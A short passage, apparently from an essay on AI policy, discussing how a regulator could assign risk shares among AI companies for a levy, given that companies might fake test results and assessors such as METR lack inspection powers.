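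That argument depends on errors being honest mistakes. If A can fake its test results, A's risk may be attributed to B, and including safeguards could be worse than ignoring them. How much a regulator can use beyond verified inputs therefore depends on whether assessors can inspect a company without its permission. METR can't, but bank regulators can, which is why the FDIC is able to base 30% of its main score on examiners' ratings.

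The other response is to publish ranges and admit that the estimates depend on judgement. This works for researchers and legislators, who can see which conclusions hold across the whole range. A levy requires a single figure, so the regulator would have to announce in advance how it will pick one. Otherwise companies will argue for whichever end of the range suits them.

Separate ranges can also mislead, because if A, B and C each have a range of 10% to 60%, they can't all be at 60%. It would be better to publish several complete sets of shares, each adding up to 100% and listed with its assumptions. One set might assume that A's filters work as well as A says, and another that they let through three times as much. Readers could then see which other companies' shares fall when A's rises.
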